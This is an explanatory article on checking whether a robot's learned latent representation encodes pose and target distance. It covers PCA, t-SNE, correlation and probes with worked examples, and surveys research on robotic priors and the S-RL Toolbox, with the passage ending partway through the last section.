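# Using PCA and t-SNE to check whether a learned representation encodes physical quantities such as pose and target distance

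## What PCA, t-SNE and correlation measure

Principal component analysis (PCA) and t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) are two methods for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The statisticians Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling developed PCA in the early twentieth century, and t-SNE dates from 2008. Researchers who build robots and simulated agents use both to check whether the neural networks that turn camera images into actions have learned physical facts about the scene, such as where the robot is, which way it faces, or how far it is from a target. For a quick check, they usually collect the network's internal vectors for a few thousand images, project them to two dimensions, colour each point by the true value of the physical quantity, and look for a pattern in the colours. They often report a correlation coefficient with the plot.

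For example, a fixed camera might record a robot arm and a small target on the table below it. One image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colour channels holds 12,288 numbers. An encoder, the part of the model that turns an observation into a vector, compresses them into perhaps 32. This shorter list is the latent vector, and the set of possible latent vectors is the latent space. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes how the rest of the model computes actions or value estimates from the latent vector instead of the image. If the scene comes from a simulator, the researcher also has the ground truth, which is the exact position of the gripper and the target, and the pose (position and orientation) of anything else that moves.

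Encoders of this kind mostly learn without access to the true values of quantities such as pose and target distance. *State Representation Learning for Control* (Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018) names position, distance, angle and orientation as physical features that a learned state should correlate with. Training doesn't force any particular coordinate to hold the target's position, so the correlation has to be checked.

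### Readable, simply laid out, used

"The representation encodes the target's position" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

Saying that a representation encodes the target's position can mean that a specified small model, called a probe, predicts the position from the latent vectors of images not used to train the probe. This is a fairly weak claim about information, because a strong enough probe could also predict the position from the raw image, where the target is visible.

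Encoding the target's position can mean that the position has a simple layout in the latent space. Moving the target one centimetre to the right then shifts the latent vector by about the same amount in about the same direction, wherever the target started. Even the simplest probe can read the position from such a layout. But a readable position doesn't imply a simple layout, because a flexible probe can also recover the position from a very tangled one.

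Encoding the target's position can also mean that the model uses it, so that changing its value in the latent vector changes the model's predictions or actions as it should. Suppose engineers train the arm with the target always near the centre of the table. The arm can succeed by reaching for the centre every time. Its encoder may still preserve the target's exact position because the pixels show it, and a probe would then find it even if the arm never uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the latent vector and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. Echchahed and Castro describe one version, in which the researcher perturbs single dimensions of the representation and measures how much the policy or value output changes.

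PCA and t-SNE plots show how a model's representations are arranged, and a probe tests whether a quantity such as pose can be decoded from them. None of these methods runs the rest of the model, so none can establish that the model uses that quantity.

### PCA, worked through on five images

PCA finds the directions in which data points spread most. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, define the first principal component as the linear combination of the variables with the largest variance. Each later component has the largest variance among combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

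PCA first subtracts each coordinate's mean to centre the data on the origin. It then computes the covariance matrix, which has each coordinate's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it stretches without turning. The stretching factor, or eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along that direction. The plot shows the centred data projected onto the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A component's explained variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

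A toy encoder with two latent coordinates, z₁ and z₂, can illustrate all of this. It encodes five images of a target on the table. In A and B the target is in the middle, under a bright lamp in A and a dim one in B. In the other three the lamp is at half strength, and the target is 10 cm right of the middle in C, 10 cm left of it in D, and in the middle in E.

| Image | z₁, z₂ | After centring | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
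|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bright) | 9, 5 | 4, 2 | 4.47 | 0 |
| B (dim) | 1, 1 | −4, −2 | −4.47 | 0 |
| C (target right) | 6, 1 | 1, −2 | 0 | 2.24 |
| D (target left) | 4, 5 | −1, 2 | 0 | −2.24 |
| E (neutral) | 5, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The means are 5 and 3. Dividing the sums of squares and products by n − 1 = 4 gives variances of 8.5 and 4 and a covariance of 3. The eigenvalues solve λ² − 12.5λ + 25 = 0, so they are 10 and 2.5. The direction (2, 1) has eigenvalue 10, because 8.5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 20 and 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, which is ten times (2, 1). The perpendicular direction (1, −2) has eigenvalue 2.5. Scaled to unit length, these directions are the two principal components, and they explain 80% and 20% of the variance.

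The first component captures the lamp and the second captures the target, so a plot of only the first would put images C, D and E at the same point. PCA doesn't use information about which quantity the researcher cares about. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) lists among the method's assumptions that large variances carry the important structure, and calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. It holds in the tutorial's own example, where three cameras film a ball bouncing on a spring and each frame gives six numbers. PCA recovers the single line along which the ball moves because almost nothing else in the film changes. On the robot's table, the arm sweeps across the whole image while the target may cover a few dozen pixels, and there is no particular reason for the encoder to give the target much variance.

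The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. A plot can therefore flip left to right between two software packages, and a correlation of −0.9 with a component indicates as strong a linear relationship as one of +0.9.

A more serious problem is that PCA depends on the scale of each coordinate. Multiplying z₂ by ten in the toy example turns the first component almost parallel to z₂, and that component then accounts for 98.5% of the variance. If both coordinates are instead rescaled to unit variance, the two components account for 76% and 24%. Rescaling doesn't change the information in the latent vectors, and a later layer could undo it with one multiplication. Jolliffe and Cadima recommend standardising variables first when they are in different units. Latent coordinates have no units, so it is not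 obvious whether to standardise them, and a paper should at least state whether it did.

The variance explained by the first two components indicates how well a two-dimensional PCA plot represents the full data. Jolliffe and Cadima run PCA on nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, where the first two components explain 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so the plot is a very good approximation of the nine-dimensional data. If the first two components of a 32-dimensional latent space together explain 30%, two points that touch in the plot may be far apart in the latent space.

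PCA is also linear. Shlens gives the example of a rider on a Ferris wheel, where the wheel's angle fully describes the rider's position but PCA cannot recover it. For points spread evenly around a unit circle, the variance is ½ in every direction, so each component explains 50% of the variance and the direction of the axes is arbitrary. A two-dimensional plot still shows a ring, and colouring the points by angle shows the colours in order around it, but no single component matches the angle. The same problem applies to a robot's heading, which is also an angle.

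### t-SNE, step by step

t-SNE gives up on projection. Every data point gets a free position on the page, and an optimiser moves the positions around until points that are near neighbours in the latent space are near neighbours on the page too. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, start by turning distances into neighbour probabilities. For a point xᵢ, every other point xⱼ gets

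pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

which is a bell curve centred on xᵢ, normalised so that the probabilities sum to one. The width σᵢ differs from point to point, and the user controls it through a setting called perplexity, defined as 2 to the power of the entropy (in bits) of the distribution around xᵢ. It works as a soft count of neighbours. Take a point with three others at distances 1, 2 and 3. With σ = 1 their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the perplexity is 1.7: in effect, fewer than two neighbours. With σ = 2 they are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and the perplexity is 2.8. The user picks one perplexity for the whole data set, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that produces it at each point. Where the data are dense the bell comes out narrow, and where they are sparse it comes out wide. The algorithm then averages the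 two directions, pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ) / 2n for n points, so that an outlier still has some pull on the map.

Positions on the page, yᵢ, get similarities of their own, with a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

t-SNE measures similarity between points on the map with a Student t-distribution, whose tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a two-dimensional map has too little room. Eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in two dimensions. A map that placed close neighbours accurately would not have enough room for moderately distant points, which would crowd together in the middle. Before normalisation, the Gaussian exp(−d²) falls to 0.01 at a distance of 2.1, while the Student curve falls to 0.01 only at about 10. Moderately dissimilar points can therefore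 sit very far apart on the map and still match their similarity in the original data.

The mismatch between the two sets of similarities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs. It is lopsided. Tearing two true neighbours apart costs a lot, and placing two strangers side by side costs little. Gradient descent reduces C from a random start near the origin, using

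∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

which behaves like a set of springs, pulling pairs together where the page has them too far apart and pushing them away where it has them too close. The original experiments ran 1,000 such steps and multiplied every pᵢⱼ by four for the first 50, so that clusters formed early with empty space between them. The cost has many local minima, and two random starts can end in two different maps.

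The t-SNE cost C depends only on distances between map points, so rotating or reflecting the whole map leaves it unchanged. The horizontal and vertical axes therefore have no meaning, and a correlation between "t-SNE dimension 1" and distance to the target applies only to one run of the optimiser. Cluster size has no meaning either, because σᵢ adapts to local density. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows an example in which two clusters appear about the same size in the t-SNE plot, although one is ten times as dispersed as the other in the original data.

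Gaps between clusters are nearly as unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the true arrangement, but lower values made the clusters look equidistant. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried worked. When they plotted 500 points of pure noise in 100 dimensions, a perplexity of 2 produced convincing clumps. Another of their tests is the most relevant to anyone hoping to see a heading in a plot. They placed a tight group of points inside a much looser one in 50 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 50 the loose group appeared as a circle, although the data contained no ring. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that nobody can reliably infer the strength of the clustering in the data from the plot.

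t-SNE is good at keeping neighbours together, which can be very informative about pose. van der Maaten and Hinton applied it to photographs of 20 objects, each turned through 72 equally spaced orientations. Many of the objects formed closed loops, with each full turn of the object tracing the loop once. Where an object looked alike from front and back, the loop folded so that the two views met. Four toy cars formed parallel strips aligned by orientation, because different cars facing the same way look similar. The class labels determined only the colours of the points, not their positions.

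But the inputs there were pixels, reduced to 30 dimensions with PCA, and no learned encoder was involved. A loop in a t-SNE plot of latent vectors may therefore reflect structure that was already in the images. Making the same plot from raw pixels is a quick way to check whether the encoder added anything.

Researchers often misread these plots. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis, 75 of which used t-SNE, and found that 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. According to the paper, t-SNE is suited to identifying neighbours, outliers and clusters, while PCA is suited to judging how far apart points or clusters are and how dense the clusters are. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers also widely use PCA to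 find clusters, which it does poorly. By these criteria, PCA is the method for checking whether a latent space stretches evenly as the gripper moves away from the target, and t-SNE is the method for checking whether frames with similar target distances end up as neighbours.

### Correlation, R² and probes

The Pearson correlation of two lists of numbers is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, r = cov(x, y) / (sd(x) · sd(y)). It is 1 or −1 when the points fall exactly on a sloping line, and 0 when the best-fitting line is flat, though the two quantities may still have a nonlinear relationship.

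Correlation also depends on the choice of axis. In the five-image example, the target's position has a correlation of 0.24 with z₁, −0.71 with z₂ and exactly 1 with the second principal component. A score such as ground truth correlation (GTC), which takes the largest absolute correlation with any single latent coordinate, would give 0.71 here, even though the latent vector encodes the position exactly.

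Probes get round this by combining coordinates. A linear probe predicts ŷ = w · z + b, where z is the latent vector and the weights w and constant b are fitted while the encoder stays frozen. For the toy encoder, 2z₁ − 4z₂ + 2 gives the target's position in centimetres on all five images. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which attached linear classifiers to the layers of image networks and found that the classes became easier to separate with a linear boundary at each deeper layer. Researchers working on robots and game-playing agents adopted the method to predict true states. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer, so it can fit curved relationships that a linear probe cannot.

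The usual score for a probe that predicts a number is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and on new data a bad probe can go below 0. It helps to turn R² back into physical units. If the target positions have a standard deviation of 10 cm, an R² of 0.90 leaves a typical error of 10 × √0.10 ≈ 3.2 cm, which may be enough for the gripper to miss. An R² of 0.99 leaves 1 cm.

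The score has to come from held-out data. A linear probe on 32 coordinates has 33 adjustable numbers and can in general fit 33 images perfectly, even with randomly shuffled target positions. Lesort and colleagues therefore describe the test with separate training and test sets. Robot video should be split by whole episodes, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a random split of frames would put near copies in both sets. Lesort and colleagues also cover KNN-MSE, which uses no probe and measures how much the true states of neighbours in latent space differ.

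A high held-out R² from a linear probe is evidence that the quantity is readable and has a simple layout, at least over the range the data cover. If an MLP probe succeeds where the linear probe fails, the quantity is readable but its layout is not a straight line. If both fail, the encoder may have dropped the quantity or the probes may have had too little data, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A powerful MLP probe may also compute the quantity itself, so its score can overstate what the encoder has learned. Running the same probe on the pixels, or on the output of an encoder with random weights, gives some idea of how much the probe contributes.

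None of these numbers measures whether the policy uses the encoded quantity. In the toy encoder, the target's position lies along a straight line and is perfectly readable, but a policy can still ignore it. Suppose the policy's next layer computes only 2z₁ + z₂. Adding (1, −2) to the latent vector changes the probe's reading by 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 cm, but it changes the policy's sum by 2 − 2 = 0, so the arm moves as it would have without the intervention.

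### Why heading and distance need special care

A heading is an angle, so its value wraps around from 180° to −180°. Two robots with headings of 179° and −179° face directions only 2° apart, but the raw numbers differ by 358.

Suppose an encoder represents the heading θ exactly, with one coordinate equal to cos θ and another equal to sin θ, and the headings are uniform between −π and π. Both coordinates have mean zero, so the covariance of θ with cos θ is (1/2π) ∫ θ cos θ dθ over that range, which is 0 because the integrand is odd. The cosine coordinate therefore has zero correlation with the heading, even though it stores cos θ exactly.

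For the sine, the covariance is (1/2π) ∫ θ sin θ dθ = 1. The standard deviation of θ is π/√3 ≈ 1.81 and that of sin θ is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the correlation is √6/π ≈ 0.78. This value depends on the range the simulator uses to record headings, even when the robot and encoder stay the same. If headings run from 0 to 2π, the sine's correlation becomes −0.78. If they run from −π/2 to 3π/2, the sine's correlation is zero and the cosine's is −0.78.

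A linear probe that predicts the raw angle from both coordinates together still reaches an R² of only 6/π² ≈ 0.61, wherever the angle wraps, even though the latent space contains the heading perfectly. Using sin θ and cos θ as two separate targets fixes this. The probe then reaches an R² of 1 on each, and the two-argument arctangent converts the two predictions back into an angle, whose error can be reported in degrees, measured the short way round the circle. If the robot only ever turns within 30° of straight ahead, the problem matters little, because the sine is nearly a straight line over that range and its correlation with the raw angle is above 0.999.

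Correlation can miss distance to the target for a different reason, because that distance depends on the positions of two objects. Suppose the gripper and the target are on a rail at positions g and t, so the distance between them is D = |g − t|. Each position is independently −1, 0 or 1, with equal probability. When g = −1, D is 0, 1 or 2, with mean 1. The mean is ⅔ when g = 0 and 1 again when g = 1. These means are symmetric around g = 0, so the best-fit line of D against g is flat and the correlation between g and D is exactly zero. The same calculation gives zero correlation between t and D.

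Mirroring the whole rail changes the sign of g and t but not D. If the positions are symmetric about the middle, the mirrored scene is as likely as the original. Their contributions to the covariance of D with g or t therefore cancel, so the covariance is zero. The same reasoning holds for positions on a table top.

A linear probe that receives both g and t still gets an R² of 0 for distance, although g and t determine it completely. An MLP probe can reach an R² of 1 with only two hidden units, because |g − t| = max(0, g − t) + max(0, t − g). A poor linear score for distance is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has lost the target, and it makes more sense to probe the two positions separately first. A plot can also show a pattern that the correlation coefficient misses. In a plot of g against t coloured by distance, the points with zero distance lie along the diagonal and the colour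 changes gradually towards two opposite corners, even though neither g nor t correlates with distance.

How the researcher samples the scenes can also reverse the result. If the gripper stays on the left half of the rail and the target on the right, each uniformly distributed over its half, then D = t − g. The correlations with D change to 0.71 for the target and −0.71 for the gripper, and the linear probe predicts D perfectly. If the target never moves, distance depends only on the gripper's position, so an encoder that discards the target can still produce a smoothly coloured plot and a high R² for "distance to target".

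## Mobile robots: principal components plotted against true poses

Researchers compared the axes of low-dimensional maps with known physical quantities before they applied deep learning to robots. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) introduced Isomap, a nonlinear alternative to PCA, and tested it on 698 synthetic images of a face. Each image had 64 by 64 pixels and so was a point in 4,096 dimensions, but only the head's left-right pose, its up-down pose and the lighting direction varied. Isomap links each image to its nearest neighbours (six in this test) and estimates the distance between dissimilar images by adding up the lengths of the links between them. It then places the images in a few dimensions so that straight-line distances match those sums. One axis of the resulting map correlated with left-right pose at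 0.99, another with up-down pose at 0.90 and the third with lighting direction at 0.92. PCA overestimated the number of dimensions in the same images.

Isomap worked directly on the pixels, so these correlations describe the images rather than a trained network. Roboticists later made the same comparison with latent vectors.

### Robotic priors

*State Representation Learning in Robotics* (Jonschkowski and Brock, 2014) proposed training a robot's encoder without true positions, using general facts about physical interaction called robotic priors. *Learning Robotic Perception Through Prior Knowledge* (Jonschkowski, 2018) sets out the full method, which turns four of the priors into terms of a loss function, the number that training is meant to minimise. In the table, sₜ is the latent vector at time t and Δsₜ = sₜ₊₁ − sₜ is its change over one step. Each loss is an average over the steps or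 pairs of moments in the second column.

| Term | Applies to | Loss | Value if all latent vectors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal coherence | every step | ‖Δsₜ‖² | 0 |
| Proportionality | two moments with the same action | (‖Δs₂‖ − ‖Δs₁‖)² | 0 |
| Repeatability | two moments with the same action | exp(−‖s₂ − s₁‖²) · ‖Δs₂ − Δs₁‖² | 0 |
| Causality | two moments with the same action but different rewards | exp(−‖s₂ − s₁‖²) | 1 |

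When a robot drives forward twice, the proportionality prior favours latent steps of equal length. The repeatability prior also favours steps in the same direction, but mainly when the two starting points are close together in the latent space. A fifth prior, simplicity, has no loss term; the researcher applies it by giving the encoder few outputs.

An encoder that mapped every image to the same point would satisfy every term except causality. Causality is the only term that pushes latent vectors apart, and Jonschkowski observed that its gradient stayed larger than any other term's throughout training, because it had to balance all the others combined.

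In the simplest experiment, a simulated robot moved around a square room 45 units wide, with walls of different colours. It could not turn, but at each step it chose one of five velocities (−6, −3, 0, 3 or 6 units) along each axis. It received a reward of 10 near the top right corner and −1 for touching a wall. A wide-angle camera gave it colour images of 16 by 16 pixels, or 768 numbers. After the robot had taken 5,000 random actions, Jonschkowski trained a linear encoder with two outputs and plotted the latent vectors. They formed a square, and when he coloured the points by reward, the colours matched the layout of rewards in the room.

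Reward is a coarse substitute for location. It is zero in most of the room, so the colours can confirm where the corner and the walls are, but they can't show whether the interior is distorted. The plot's square outline is some further evidence that the representation encodes location, since the robot's possible locations also fill a square.

An encoder with only two outputs can only produce a two-dimensional picture, so Jonschkowski repeated the experiment with five outputs, added seven moving shapes to the floor and walls as distractors, and ran PCA on the latent vectors. All but the first two eigenvalues were close to zero, so the latent vectors lay almost exactly on a plane, which again corresponded to the robot's location. This is about the best case for a PCA plot, because the two plotted components hold nearly all the variance. However, the distractors were fairly easy to ignore. They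 matched their backgrounds in the green and blue channels, so an encoder could remove them by disregarding red.

In a slot-car task, the robot controlled the speed of a red car and watched the track from above, while a green car drove at random speeds and had no effect on the reward. With two outputs, the latent vectors formed a ring that matched the red car's position on the track. With five outputs, they filled four dimensions, with the red car's position in the first two principal components and the green car's in the third and fourth. According to Jonschkowski, the red car sometimes flew off a bend and sometimes stayed on under nearly identical conditions, so the causality term pushed the latent vectors for those moments apart, and the green car's position happened to distinguish them. A reader who saw only the first two components would have wrongly concluded that the encoder had discarded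 the green car.

The number of components can differ from the number of physical quantities. Each car's position on the track is one number, but a closed loop needs two dimensions for its start and end to meet.

Matching a single principal component to a single coordinate is also unreliable here. The four loss terms depend only on distances and on differences between steps, so rotating all the latent vectors together doesn't change the loss. If the robot visits the square room evenly, its position also varies equally in every direction, so PCA could return axes at any angle. Even with a perfect encoder, a first component at 45° to the walls would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the robot's x-position.

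Jonschkowski also trained a policy on the encoder's five outputs alone, in a harder version of the task where the robot could turn. The policy received an average reward of about 430 per 50-step episode and needed only about one more step to reach the goal than a policy given the true position and the sine and cosine of the heading. Since it had no other input, the policy must have used the spatial information in those five outputs.

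But a robot that always drives to the same corner needs only the direction and distance to that corner. To test whether the encoder had learned more, Jonschkowski froze it and trained new policies on three other tasks, one with the goal in the opposite corner. The new policies learned about as well as policies whose encoders had been trained on those tasks. This is good evidence that the latent vector encoded the robot's position in the room and not just its relation to the first target.

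He also looked up the nearest neighbours of one reference image. Those in latent space came from similar poses, while those in pixel space came from different poses with similarly arranged distractors. KNN-MSE averages this kind of comparison over many images.

### Position-velocity encoders: adding a regression

*PVEs* (Jonschkowski, Hafner and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to moving objects. Its position-velocity encoder turns one image into five "position" numbers, and computes velocity by subtracting the previous position and multiplying by a constant. A slowness loss penalises the squared distance between successive positions, and a variation loss, the average of exp(−distance) over random pairs, pushes positions apart. Other terms penalise abrupt changes in velocity, and none of the losses uses the reward.

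PCA plots of the positions looked convincing. For a pendulum, the points formed a circle and every component after the second was near zero. For a pole hinged on a moving cart, the points formed a tube, with the cart's position along its length and the pole's angle around it. The colours again showed reward.

In addition to plotting the latent vectors, Jonschkowski and colleagues measured how well they encode positions and velocities. They trained an MLP probe with three hidden layers to predict the true values from the latent vectors, and tested it on separate data. The table gives the range of mean squared errors for each object, calculated with normalised true values. In the cart-pole rows, the positions include the sine and cosine of the pole's angle.

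| Task and object | Position error | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, camera follows the cart | 0.0007–0.0013 | 0.0069–0.0110 |
| Cart-pole, static camera | 0.0015–0.0033 | 0.0198–0.0264 |
| Ball in cup: the ball | 0.0187–0.0294 | 0.1535–0.2359 |
| Ball in cup: the cup | 0.0622–0.0645 | 0.6372–0.6654 |

If the normalisation gave each quantity unit variance, the error equals 1 − R², so R² would be above 0.998 for the cart's position with either camera but only about 0.35 for the cup's velocity. The PCA plot for the cup task clearly separated the moments when the ball was in the cup, so on its own it would have made the encoder look much better. The cup can cross its whole range in a few time steps, which contradicts the slowness prior, and the encoder represented it poorly.

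The errors were also consistent with performance on the tasks. On cart-pole, the policy reached optimal performance with the moving camera but not with the static one, whose errors were roughly twice as large. On ball in cup, the policy outperformed one trained on a random encoder but did not solve the task consistently. Jonschkowski and colleagues used random encoders as a baseline only for control, not for the regression, so it is unclear how much of the low error is due to the probe. Since the probe was an MLP, the evidence for a simple layout still comes from the plots.

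### Five encoders compared by eye

In *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Reward-shaped Priors* (2020), Botteghi, Obbink and colleagues at the University of Twente set out to use PCA, t-SNE and correlation to test whether an encoder captured a wheeled robot's x-position, y-position, heading and distance to its target. The robot was a TurtleBot 3 with a camera and a laser scanner. Their priors compare rewards, whereas the original priors compared actions. For example, two steps with similar changes in reward should move the latent vector by similar amounts, and moments with different rewards should have latent vectors that lie apart.

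This design makes a correlation with target distance harder to interpret. In one version of the task, the reward away from obstacles and the target was 1 − exp(ηd), where d is the distance to the target and η is a constant, so the loss already contained information about target distance during training. A high correlation would still show that the latent vector encodes the distance, but it would be weak evidence that an encoder learns it from sensor data when the reward doesn't include it. The second version of the reward used the robot's heading relative to the target instead of d, so it can serve as a control. If distance information appears under both rewards, the formula for the first can't be the only source.

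*Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Robotics Priors in Continuous Action Spaces* (Botteghi, Alaa and colleagues, 2021) adapts the priors to robots that choose speeds from a continuous range. These robots rarely repeat an action exactly, so the loss weights each pair of moments by exp(−β‖a₁ − a₂‖²), which is close to 1 for similar actions a₁ and a₂. The temporal coherence term becomes (‖Δsₜ‖ exp(−α‖aₜ‖))², which allows a larger latent step after a larger action. The causality term no longer uses reward, and pushes apart the latent states of any two moments with similar actions.

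They compared five encoders:

- one trained with the new priors;
- one trained with the original robotic priors, adapted to treat similar actions as equal;
- one trained with the reward-shaped priors from 2020;
- one trained with the priors from Morik, Rastogi and colleagues (2019), in *State Representation Learning with Robotic Priors for Partially Observable Environments*, minus a landmark term that needs true states;
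- an autoencoder, which learns to compress its input and reconstruct it.

The four encoders trained with priors had five outputs each, and the autoencoder had 20. For one simulated environment, a figure compares the robot's true poses with the first two principal components of each encoder's latent vectors. Botteghi and colleagues judged that the new priors gave a latent space that "appears to be the smoothest and most coherent with the true state space". Morik's priors gave a good but less smooth latent space. The reward-shaped priors lost some smoothness near obstacles, where the reward jumps, and the original priors disrupted the smoothness by forcing together states with similar actions. The autoencoder's plot was the hardest to interpret.

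Botteghi and colleagues did not define "smooth" or "coherent". From their discussion of the panels, "smooth" seems to mean that the points vary gradually, without breaks or clumps, and "coherent" that their arrangement resembles that of the true poses. They judged both by eye and gave no correlation, probe error or explained variance. They could have calculated such measures, since they had the true poses, and Morik and colleagues had already introduced "validation networks" to help visualise and quantify what an encoder had learned.

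Explained variance would have been especially useful because each panel shows only two dimensions, while a faithful copy of the pose could fill four, two for position and two for heading. The autoencoder's panel shows two dimensions out of 20, and the others show two out of five, so the disorder in the autoencoder's panel might come from the projection.

Botteghi and colleagues then trained a policy on each encoder and measured how often the robot reached its target without a collision. The encoder trained with the new priors succeeded most often, which they attribute to its smoother representation. In the text, they give no success rates and don't rank the other four encoders, so the agreement they report between plots and performance covers only the best encoder. Two unrelated rankings of five encoders would agree on the best one 20% of the time.

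The policy's success is better evidence than the plot that the encoder captures position. Start poses and targets changed from episode to episode, and the policy received the latent vector, the target's coordinates and its own previous action. Of these inputs, only the latent vector could have contained the robot's position, so a policy that reliably reaches new targets must be using position information from the encoder. This doesn't show that the encoder represents target distance, because the policy received the target's coordinates separately.

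### How much of the smoothness comes from the loss

Four of the five encoders were trained with a loss that directly penalises large steps between successive latent vectors. Such an encoder tends to give smooth trajectories whatever it encodes, and PCA can produce regular curves from almost any smoothly changing sequence.

Suppose daylight from a window fades steadily while the robot in Jonschkowski's square room takes its 5,000 steps. One candidate latent coordinate stores the robot's x-position, and another stores the brightness, scaled to the same 45-unit range. If the robot picks its five velocities equally often, the mean squared step in x is (36 + 9 + 0 + 9 + 36)/5 = 18, ignoring noise and walls. Brightness changes by 45/5,000 = 0.009 per step, which gives a squared step of 0.000081. Brightness therefore scores over 200,000 times better than position on temporal coherence.

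Brightness also scores zero, the best possible score, on proportionality and repeatability, because it changes by the same amount after every action. Only the original causality term favours location, since moments with different rewards tend to occur in different places but may have similar brightness. The 2021 version leaves out the reward, so location loses this advantage. An encoder that stored only the time of day could then produce a smooth plot. Colouring the points by the robot's true x-position would reveal this, because neighbouring points would have unrelated colours.

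The encoders find pose partly because the light in the simulated rooms doesn't fade and the robot's pose is nearly the only thing that changes slowly. Jonschkowski's comparison of policies supports this reading, because when distractors were present, features chosen only for changing slowly gave worse policies than the full set of priors. Botteghi and colleagues also note that it is hard to build a coherent representation with the original priors when the scene's appearance varies heavily at random. *Deep unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors* (Lesort, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) examines this weakness.

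The autoencoder's last place is hard to interpret. Its loss treats every observation separately, and Botteghi and colleagues note that consecutive observations are not guaranteed to have nearby latent vectors. Ranking it on smoothness against four encoders trained to be smooth largely measures the difference in training. The autoencoder might still encode the pose in a nonlinear form that an MLP probe could recover. Probes for x, y and the sine and cosine of the heading, scored on held-out trajectories, would have compared all five encoders more fairly.

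A better-structured latent space does not always help the policy. In a master's thesis at Twente, *Unifying state representation learning with intrinsic motivations in reinforcement learning*, Wittenstrom (2021) trained encoders on data from four exploration strategies in two environments, one with simple, consistent visual features and one with complex distractors. Better structural scores seemed to go with better policies in the simple environment and worse ones in the complex environment. Wittenstrom suspected that the distractors had caused the latent vectors to cluster in ways that disrupted policy learning.

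## Goal-based robot tasks: encoders that miss the target

The wheeled robots in the previous section did not need their encoders to locate the target, because either it stayed in one place or the policy received its coordinates. Researchers at ENSTA ParisTech set a harder problem, in which the target starts each episode in a new random place and the robot can locate it only from the camera image.

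*S-RL Toolbox* (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, 2018) released the tasks as free software, together with measures for comparing encoders. *Decoupling Feature Extraction from Policy Learning* (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, 2019) then compared several ways of training an encoder on these tasks. The networks and scenes are simple by current standards, but both papers scored encoders separately on the robot's position and the target's position, and reported those scores alongside the reward that a policy earned with each encoder.

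### The tasks and the encoders

In the navigation task, a small robot moves forward, backward, left or right towards a cylinder on the floor. It earns +1 for reaching the target, −1 for hitting a wall and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts at most 250 steps, which caps the total reward at 250. A second version uses an "omnibot", a three-wheeled robot that can drive in any direction, with an overhead camera and printed codes marking the robot and the target. In a third task, a robotic arm reaches for a target on a table, and the episode ends after five touches.

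For the 2019 comparison, Raffin and colleagues trained each encoder on 20,000 images from a robot acting at random. The encoder turned a 224-by-224-pixel image into 200 numbers. They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a policy that received only those numbers.

The learned encoders combined three losses. The autoencoder loss penalises errors in reconstructing the image, the inverse-model loss penalises errors in predicting the robot's action from the latent vectors before and after it, and the reward-prediction loss penalises errors made by a small network that predicts the reward from latent vectors. "SRL Combination" (SRL is state representation learning) applied all three losses to the same 200 outputs. "SRL Splits" applied reconstruction and reward prediction to 198 outputs and the inverse model to the other two. The baselines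 were an encoder trained on the true positions, an untrained network with random weights, and the robotic priors of the previous section.

### Why training can leave out the target

For example, a robot on a rail might be at position r, with the target at t. An action a moves the robot to r + a. If the latent vector holds only r, subtracting the first latent vector from the second gives a, so the inverse model makes no error. The target is in the same place in both frames, so storing t can't reduce the error. The inverse loss doesn't penalise storing t either, so some information about the target may remain in the latent vector by accident.

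This argument depends partly on the actions being random. If the recorded robot had been driving towards the target, the target's position would help to predict the action in cases where the two frames left it ambiguous, such as when a wall had stopped the robot.

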